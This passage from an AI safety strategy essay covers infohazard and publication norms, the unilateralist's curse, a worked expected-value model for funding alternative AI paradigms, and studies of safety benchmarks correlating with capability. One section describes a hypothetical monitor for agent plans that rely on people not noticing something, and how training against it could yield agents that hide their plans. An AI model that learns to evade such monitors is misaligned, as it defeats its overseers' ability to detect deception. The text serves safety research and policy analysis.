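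The team's fear had some basis. In a later discussion, one member put the chance that Soares's way of thinking was useful for capabilities at 15%. If it was, the member put the chance that it would spread at 15% if the team was careful and 50% if the team talked to lots of people without publishing. The combined risk was therefore about 2% in the first case and 7.5% in the second, though the same member admitted that it is hard to distinguish a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such cases. Soares also explained that his agreement had left decisions about sharing to a member of the team, and that the others had perhaps not realised this. The team may therefore have been following a stricter rule than he had set.

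### Conjecture's written rules

Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, published its rules on what to share, partly so that other organisations could hold it to them. The rules apply to anything that could help someone build more capable AI, such as code, a technique or a theory that trains networks faster. They even cover Conjecture's interest in a publicly known technique, because revealing that interest might draw attention to the technique.

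Each project gets one of three labels:

- **Secret:** Only people on a written list may know about it. The list can include outsiders.
- **Private:** Members of loosely defined groups may know, for instance everyone at Conjecture and one other laboratory. Conjecture tries to use this label sparingly because nobody can say exactly who is in such a group.
- **Public:** Anyone may know. Posts on alignment forums count as public.

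Conjecture labels whole projects or collections of code where it can, because individual ideas are very hard to track. When a project starts, its leader chooses the label together with an "infohazard coordinator" (an infohazard is information that does harm by spreading). The coordinator, who was Connor Leahy when Conjecture published the rules, has access to every secret. Anyone can ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Any new technical project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret.

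Conjecture's rules require more agreement to relax a label than to impose one. Every member and the coordinator must agree before a project moves from secret to private. Making it public requires the agreement of every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. When Conjecture published the rules, it was still recruiting these outsiders and was considering Yudkowsky and Christiano, among others. Conjecture avoids trying to make public information private again, since this rarely works and may attract attention.

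The lists are short because a secret told to everyone in the company will probably get out. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that 30 people all keep them is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or 21%. At 99% each it is 74%, and at 90% it is 4%.

Conjecture also expected secrecy to be hard on its staff, many of whom were young immigrants whose friends were mostly colleagues. Lonely or stressed people are more likely to reveal secrets. The company considered giving people at least one project they could discuss, or letting a trusted friend know the outline of a secret without the technical details.

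These rules would have spared Kwa's team some of its confusion, because everyone would have known what they could say and whom to ask. They also concentrate power in the coordinator, who sees everything and decides whether a leak was deliberate and therefore grounds for dismissal. A deputy judges the case if the coordinator is the suspect, but people outside a secret project still can't check whether it has to stay secret.

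### Who gains more from an open paper

The alignment researcher Tamsin Leake goes further than Conjecture and thinks researchers should stop publishing ideas about AI altogether. In Leake's view, building an aligned superintelligence is much harder than building just any superintelligence, far more people with far more money are trying to do the latter, and the outcome depends on which group succeeds first. Leake also thinks nearly every alignment design is only a few changes away from a dangerous one, so publishing useful ideas will mostly help the larger group. Leake would share ideas only in private, among trusted alignment researchers, and use public forums to teach people to reason better.

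Leake also rejects the usual excuses for publishing dangerous ideas. Drawing attention to an idea that is already public can make it do more harm. Calling an idea dangerous tells readers that it is powerful. A push in the wrong direction is still bad, even if it is too small for anyone to notice. Leake concedes that alignment research would be harder without open communication, and that no good system exists for sharing the work privately.

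*Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (Beren, 2023) argues nearly the opposite. Capabilities researchers share their work freely and get quick feedback from experiments, so a safety field that keeps its ideas secret will fall further behind. Beren had often heard people describe an idea as extremely dangerous, then learned that it had been in the literature for years and didn't work very well. The people who came up with the idea hadn't searched the literature because they didn't intend to pursue it. Even when a simple idea is unpublished, several doctoral students have probably tried it and failed, since failures are hard to publish.

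Secrecy also distorts a field socially. People gain status by claiming to have a dangerous idea, and nobody can challenge the claim without seeing the idea. Managers can use secret reasons to deflect criticism or stop employees from telling each other about bad behaviour. Beren would accept secrecy for a technique that made training 100 times faster. Otherwise, anyone who calls an idea an infohazard should have strong evidence that it substantially advances capabilities, works on real systems at scale, isn't already known and has no particular value for safety.

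Beren and Leake start from the same fact, that capabilities researchers greatly outnumber safety researchers. If 100 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities, a paper that saves each field ten person-years of work moves safety forward by about five weeks and capabilities by about nine hours, so publishing it helps safety catch up. But if the paper contains a method that makes everyone in both fields 1% more productive, safety doesn't catch up at all. If the method also opens a profitable new line of work, companies can put far more people on it than safety groups can. Beren's argument therefore applies to a paper that saves others a particular piece of work, and Leake's applies to a general method or a new paradigm.

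A critic of Beren who expects another paradigm change in AI objected to the condition about scale. The critic argued that the first rockets would have been much worse than the aeroplanes of the time, and that most rocket parts do nothing by themselves, but each part brought rockets nearer. The most hazardous AI research, the critic thought, might be obscure theoretical neuroscience that doesn't yet produce anything impressive. This objection applies to most alternatives to language models. The critic also pointed out that people are always announcing the next paradigm and nobody listens. A vague claim by an unknown person is therefore fairly safe, but ready-to-run code or a lecture by a famous speaker is not.

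Some people doubt that this research has a safe part that could be published separately. In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, one participant argued that whatever lets people understand a network well enough to align it will also let them improve it, much as quantum mechanics doesn't divide into a theory for reactors and a theory for bombs. Another quoted the argument that interpretability tools, like other software, become good only when thousands of people use them and complain. On this view, advancing capabilities by six months within five years would be worthwhile if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

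The record so far is only partly reassuring. Developers have credited interpretability work for several advances, including H3, but according to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, none is known to have reached the leading models. It cautions that each harmless case is weak evidence, because few advances of any kind last, and that a single success could have a very large effect. However, *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that people can describe almost anything as speeding AI up, and that the resulting fear is paralysing the field.

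Soares later guessed that interpretability was not yet close to insights that would significantly advance capabilities, and that keeping its research private would stunt the field's growth. But he expected the field to find such insights before it learned enough to make AI safe, and thought it would need privacy by then. He favoured a network of researchers across organisations who would share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learned to push the frontier. Beren doubts that a trusted circle can do enough, because most of the insights a young field needs will come from people its founders have never met.

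Researchers can also avoid much of the problem by choosing different projects. Neel Nanda, one of several people whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, thought that most research that would be harmful to publish is probably not worth doing. Byrnes makes this kind of choice by studying the brain's drives rather than its learning algorithm.

### When several groups have the same idea

Suppose that five groups independently discover a training method, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. They all want what is best for the world, but each has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%. The method therefore becomes public 67% of the time, although each group judges correctly 80% of the time. With *N* groups and a chance of error *p*, the chance that somebody publishes is

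1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. The most optimistic group decides for everyone, and the more groups there are, the more likely that group is to be mistaken. One of the paper's examples is the hydrogen bomb. By the late 1970s, it reports, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had kept the secret. The staff of the magazine *The Progressive* then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

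Groups that know about one another can compare their reasoning or take a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until a conference the next year settled on guidelines. But when the idea itself is dangerous, a group may have to reveal it to ask for advice. A group that can't consult anyone can imagine how the others would vote, or require a larger expected benefit before publishing. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a group acting alone should go ahead whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero. With two groups, the estimate should exceed 0.54 times its typical error, and with four it should exceed the full typical error.

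The curse also limits what one careful group can achieve. If the other four groups each have a 20% chance of publishing, there is a 59% chance that the method gets published even if the fifth group never publishes it. These figures assume that the groups mean well. A company that would profit from publishing, or a researcher who needs a job, will publish more often.

Strict rules can also block research that should be published. If release requires everyone's agreement, as at Conjecture, the most pessimistic person decides. Suppose publication would do good, but each of five members independently has a 20% chance of judging that it wouldn't. At least one of them would block it 67% of the time, while a majority vote would block it only about 6% of the time.

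Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their advice, because mavericks who ignored their contemporaries achieved a good deal of what people now regard as progress. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would presumably have been outvoted by the others with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this history its main objection. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better, and that past scholars were often too deferential for other reasons, so a push towards acting alone did some good. Scientists now win prizes for being first, which makes excessive deference much less likely. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* adds that the problem mostly affects people who don't allow for their own fallibility.

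### One result with two halves

A hypothetical non-profit with 12 staff is building a new kind of planning agent. It has discovered a training rule that improves capability by letting the agent learn a task from a tenth of the usual practice. For safety, it has also built a monitor that reads the agent's internal predictions and warns when a plan relies on people not noticing something.

The group should first search the literature and run a few small tests, because the rule may already be known or may fail on larger agents. If it fails, the group has nothing dangerous to hide. If it seems to work, some outside criticism is worth the risk of a leak. If each person independently has a 95% chance of keeping the secret, there is a 54% chance that all 12 staff keep it. Adding two outside reviewers lowers that to 49%, while adding eight lowers it to 36%, and two good reviewers would probably catch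 most of the problems that eight would.

If the group published everything, safety researchers could immediately test the monitor on the agents it was designed for. But laboratories could just as quickly have their agents start improving the rule, since the amount of practice an agent needs is easy to measure. Publishing nothing would prevent that, but it would also keep anyone else from using the monitor.

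The group can publish the monitor alone if it works on ordinary language-model agents. It can then repeat its experiments on those agents and leave the new ones out of the paper. It should check the graphs and code as well as the text, since a single learning curve could reveal that a tenfold saving is possible. If the monitor works only on agents trained with the new rule, nobody outside the group has anything to use it on, and publishing it would mostly draw attention to the rule.

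The monitor looks like interval arithmetic under MIRI's test because it makes an agent slower and more trustworthy. But a laboratory could train its agents against the monitor until the warnings stopped, and end up with agents that hide their plans better. Hobbhahn and Chan warn of the same problem with publishing tests for deception, and suggest keeping some unpublished. The group could publish the monitor but hold back some test cases, to check later whether an agent has learned to evade the monitor.

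The remaining item is the rule, which the group could hold back for six months while it tests the monitor on larger agents. It could then ask its reviewers whether to keep withholding it. Before the six months begin, the group should write up how well the monitor works on agents trained with the rule, so that the results are ready if somebody else publishes the rule first. Staying silent would then protect nothing, and other developers would need the monitor that day.

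## Calculating whether the bet is worth making, and when to stop

A funder who has estimated how laboratories will respond, what hybrids will keep and how much the work speeds up capabilities still has to turn those estimates into a funding decision. The figures below are invented to illustrate the method for one imaginary project and help show which inputs matter.

### The sum

The project has a 10% chance of technical success, meaning that the alternative does roughly what its inventors promised. Each outcome that could follow success has a probability and an effect, in percentage points, on the chance of an AI catastrophe.

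| Outcome if the project succeeds | Probability | Change in risk | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.05 | −10 | −0.50 |
| Hybrid that keeps the safety property | 0.25 | −3 | −0.75 |
| Hybrid that keeps only the capability | 0.50 | +2 | +1.00 |
| Separate second frontier | 0.20 | +3 | +0.60 |
| Total | 1.00 | | +0.35 |

Success therefore raises the risk by 0.35 points on average. Failure isn't free either, because developers can still use the project's papers and half-finished tools. Put that spillover at 0.02 points. (This would fit an acceleration of 25 days, as in the earlier example of a learning rule, if losing a whole year of preparation added about 0.3 points.) The overall change in risk is

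0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.035 + 0.018 = +0.053 points,

or about one extra chance in 1,900 of a catastrophe. On these numbers the funder should say no.

Now suppose the safety property is harder to remove, so that 0.20 of the probability moves from hybrids that keep only the capability to hybrids that keep the safety property. Their products become +0.60 and −1.35, the total for success becomes −0.65, and the overall change is

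0.1 × (−0.65) + 0.018 = −0.047 points.

The project now lowers the risk. Replacement has a 5% chance and contributes −0.05 points in both cases, so the sign changed only because more hybrids keep the safety property. A third of them keep it in the unfavourable case and 60% do in the favourable one. The project breaks even when about 47% of hybrids keep it.

Changing one other input at a time gives these results:

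| Changed input | Unfavourable case | Favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.053 | −0.047 |
| Chance of success is 20% | +0.086 | −0.114 |
| Chance of success is 2% | +0.027 | +0.007 |
| A hybrid that keeps the safety property lowers risk by only 1 point | +0.103 | +0.043 |
| A second frontier raises risk by 10 points | +0.193 | +0.093 |
| Failure adds 0.1 points | +0.125 | +0.025 |
| Replacement has a 10% chance, taken from hybrids that keep only the capability | −0.007 | −0.107 |

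A better chance of success magnifies whichever effect the project already had. If that chance is below about 3%, even the favourable project does harm, because it mostly produces spillover. The row with a 1-point benefit might fit a proof checker, whose guarantee is real but narrow. The row with a 10-point second frontier is closer to what Byrnes fears from brain-like learning, and in that case a better hybrid doesn't make the project worthwhile.

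In the last row, raising the chance of replacement from 5% to 10% changes the verdict from unfavourable to favourable, because replacement is so valuable. Wishful thinking could therefore change the result. Before accepting the higher figure, a funder should ask for a specific reason, such as a company that has agreed to switch or a law that would require it to.

### What the sum leaves out

The first omission is timing. If three quarters of the danger from language models comes before the alternative is ready, success can affect only the remaining quarter, but the spillover starts with the first paper. Under that assumption, the favourable project raises the risk by 0.002 points.

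The calculation also treats its inputs as unrelated, though a method powerful enough to succeed is also one that laboratories would want to take parts from. Suppose the method is equally likely to be powerful and easy to take parts from, with an 18% chance of success and the unfavourable outcomes, or weak and hard to take parts from, with a 2% chance and the favourable outcomes. Averaging each input before multiplying gives +0.003 points, which looks harmless, but calculating each possibility separately and then averaging the results gives +0.043.

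The third omitted factor favours the project. A working alternative is valuable as a fallback if language models prove unsafe, even if nobody adopts it before then. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) quotes Milton Friedman's remark that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". If there is a 10% chance that governments will halt language models, and a ready alternative would then lower the risk by 5 points, a project with a 10% chance of success lowers the expected risk by 0.05 points. That nearly cancels the harm in the unfavourable case. But an assessor who has already counted forced switches under replacement would be counting them twice by adding this benefit.

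Finally, the project uses people and money that could go to other work. If the same team could lower the risk by 0.06 points by making language models easier to monitor, a project worth 0.047 points is a poor use of that team and money. Greenblatt objected to steering the paradigm partly for this reason.

### How a pessimist and an optimist would fill it in

People who disagree about language models will disagree about nearly every row. Here are plausible entries for each row, with the probabilities from the unfavourable case.

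| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe from language models | 50% | 4% |
| Replacement | −30 | −1 |
| Hybrid that keeps the safety property | −5 | −0.5 |
| Hybrid that keeps only the capability | +2 | +0.5 |
| Separate second frontier | +1 | +3 |
| Technical failure | +0.05 | +0.005 |
| Overall change in risk | −0.110 | +0.072 |

The optimist can't enter −10 for replacement, because a 4% risk can't fall by 10 points. The optimist also thinks that language models have picked up useful human habits and that researchers have learned a lot about supervising them, so the main worry is a new kind of system with neither advantage. Even with the favourable probabilities, the optimist's total is +0.052.

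A pessimist, who expects language models to be very dangerous, would gain a lot if the new paradigm replaced them and lose little if it only added a second frontier. But a pessimist will probably doubt that attaching a safety check to a language model helps much. If the pessimist values that hybrid at −1 instead of −5, the project's benefit shrinks to 0.01 points and depends on a 5% chance that laboratories switch. Pessimists therefore have more reason than anyone to ask what would make laboratories switch.

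### Asking safety research not to raise capability

Some people would avoid this calculation with a simpler rule, that safety research should improve safety without raising general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed measuring how much a method improves performance on a safety goal, such as detecting unusual inputs, and whether it also raises scores that correlate with general capability, such as image recognition accuracy or rewards in Atari games. Safety has to improve relative to capability in the milder version of the rule, while capability should barely change in the stricter one.

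They reason that a smarter system makes fewer blunders but can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. Capability research already has plenty of people, so safety researchers can leave it to others and study the more capable systems when they arrive. Two of their examples apply directly to the alternatives to language models. A better world model may help an agent avoid unintended consequences, but it also makes the agent more capable. Making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate, so they advise working on honesty and calibration instead (a calibrated model is right about 70% of the time on answers it gives with 70% confidence).

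A funding program has already applied a weaker version of the strict rule. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the funder Open Philanthropy offered $20 million over two years for research on safe learning systems. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), excluded projects that would raise safety mainly by improving standard performance, but not real safety methods that also raise capability.

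The strict rule has critics. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that some abilities help safety enough to speed up on purpose, and picks reasoning about questions that have no known answers to check against, such as those in philosophy. *Request stop advancing AI capabilities* asks people to stop pushing the frontier for its own sake, but exempts alignment researchers whose work advances capabilities as an unwanted side effect. Builders of a new paradigm don't clearly qualify for this exemption, because they have to make their system powerful on purpose if it is to compete with language models.

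### What the Safetywashing study measured

The rule assumes that researchers can tell a safety gain from a capability gain. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a study that Hendrycks and Mazeika also worked on, tested whether common safety benchmarks can. They worked as follows:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, including school mathematics and medical questions. They did the same for 27 base models, which developers have trained on text but not yet turned into assistants.
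2. They put the tests on a common scale and calculated the weighted combination that best separated the models. This first principal component accounted for 71% of the variation among chat models and gave each model a capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse.

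The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the team treated anything under 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
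| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A company could improve its scores on these just by training a bigger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety, which the team called safetywashing.

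The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of what to measure. A model that gives its answers 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that gives 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, is 0.21 for the first model and about 0.05 for the second, because it also rewards accuracy. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had 20.1%. A group that promises an honest predictor should report calibration error separately.

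Members of the team discussed the method's limits in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* and its comments. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two can rise together without one causing the other. A researcher could lower a correlation by choosing which models to include. The team didn't expect the figures to stay the same for later models, and thought the method worked best among models built the same way.

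Later studies also give reason to distrust safety benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other tests of the same property, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. One popular test of bias behaved more like a test of reasoning. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024. A low correlation with capability is therefore not enough to show that a benchmark measures the intended safety property, because two tests called "refusal" may measure different things.

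*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. In one, a model has to spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' work. The official score on this benchmark had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16 with that test. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results. Two benchmarks also had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

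### Why a new paradigm fits both badly

To replace language models, an alternative has to do much of what they do. One that passed the strict test by adding no capability could at best supplement them. The test would also rule out the fallback, since a laboratory can't fall back on a system that is useless to its customers. The test makes sense for a guardrail or a monitor, but it would reject every serious attempt at replacement, good or bad.

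A correlation between safety and capability can even be good news here. If Bengio is right that the same training makes a predictor both honest and accurate, its honesty will rise with its ability. Ren and colleagues would not dismiss that honesty as merely a measure of capability, as a naive reader of *Safetywashing* would. They want training methods that tie safety to scale, so that more capable models are safer. Their correlations can't show whether safety and capability would stay linked if a laboratory changed the training.

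A new paradigm may have only three or four systems for years, and Wang and colleagues started with seven and still saw a strong correlation vanish. Tests designed for chat models may not even run on a planner or a brain-like learner. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that harm also depends on a system's users and setting. A predictor's laboratory score is therefore weak evidence about an agent built around it.

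A more suitable test would hold capability fixed. Researchers would measure whether the alternative deceives or causes harm less often than a language model that does equally well at ordinary tasks. They would then add each part of the alternative to a language model separately and measure ability and safety again. Suppose the pure alternative deceives its testers in 2% of trials and an equally able language model does so in 10%. If a hybrid deceives them in 9% of trials, and a language model as able as the hybrid does so in 10%, the hybrid has kept only an eighth of the advantage. Such results are evidence about the input that determined whether the calculation came out positive or negative, and a small team can start collecting them before it has anything worth stealing.

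### Signs that the bet is going wrong

The clearest bad sign is that laboratories adopt one component and leave the rest. In *13 arguments about a transition to neuralese AIs*, one participant expects every AI company to adopt models that reason in internal numbers instead of readable text if this makes them meaningfully more capable. The same pressure will apply to any learning method that can be separated from the rest of the safer design. In the favourable case above, moving 0.10 of the probability back to hybrids that keep only the capability makes the project slightly harmful. A group that sees laboratories adopting one component alone should stop improving and publishing it, and move its staff to safeguards that work on those hybrids.

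Hybrids may also start to beat the pure system, which makes replacement very unlikely. What the group should do then depends on whether the hybrids keep the safety property. If the favourable project's 5% chance of replacement becomes a 5% chance of hybrids that keep it, the project still lowers the risk, by 0.012 points, and the group should give up on the pure system and build the best hybrid it can. If it becomes a 5% chance of hybrids that keep only the capability, the project raises the risk by 0.013 points, and the group should wind the project down.

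The safety property may weaken as the systems grow. If the alternative deceives its testers in 1% of trials when small, 3% when ten times larger and 7% when a hundred times larger, while language models stay at 12%, it is safer at every size tested but would lose its lead if the trend continued. The group should not train the next size until it knows why the rate is rising. It could still use the small version, perhaps as a monitor.

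Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers something to track besides behaviour in hybrids that reason partly out of sight. Opaque serial depth is roughly how many consecutive steps of computation a system can take without passing through a point that people can read. If each new version of a hybrid can take more steps between readable points, oversight is getting harder even if test scores haven't changed.

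If investors are hiring the group's researchers to build the learner without its safeguards, a second frontier is already forming. The group should then stop training newcomers in the method, warn regulators, and put its effort into tests for the new kind of system. If general models can already do what the project was meant to achieve, there may no longer be a reason to continue. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning track on these grounds.

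### Deciding when to stop before starting

People who have spent years on an idea are badly placed to judge these signs. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* worries that researchers' relaxed attitude to speeding up AI may come from motivated reasoning, because they want to continue and would probably do so even if they saw a compelling case against it. The remedy is to write the rules while stopping is still cheap. For the imaginary project they might be:

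- If an outside laboratory uses the learning method without the safeguards, publish nothing more about the method.
- If a hybrid loses more than half of the safety advantage over an equally able language model, and a second training run confirms it, stop work on the learner.
- If the safeguards fall six months behind the learner, move everyone to the safeguards until they catch up.
- If no developer has agreed to a trial within three years, end the project unless its value as a fallback justifies the cost by itself.

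The second rule requires confirmation because tests are noisy. If a sound project has a 10% chance of failing each review by bad luck, it has a 57% chance of failing at least one of eight. Independently repeating any failed review cuts that chance to about 8%.

Rules like these can change the value of the bet as well as limit the damage. Suppose the favourable and unfavourable cases are equally likely. Funding the whole project blindly raises the risk by 0.003 points on average. Now let the funder pay for a small first stage that reveals which case is true, and stop if it is the unfavourable one. If stopping early leaves a spillover of 0.005 points, the average becomes

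0.5 × (−0.047) + 0.5 × 0.005 = −0.021 points,

and a bad bet has become a good one. Even if the first stage gives the right answer only 80% of the time, the average is −0.011. But this works only if the first stage doesn't give away the method.

Someone who doesn't depend on the project should decide whether a rule has been met. That person needs access to unpublished results and the power to withhold the next payment. The funder should also set aside perhaps a year's salary for each person involved. Otherwise the people who know the method best will be looking for work when the project closes, and the companies most eager to hire them may be those that want the learner without the safeguards.
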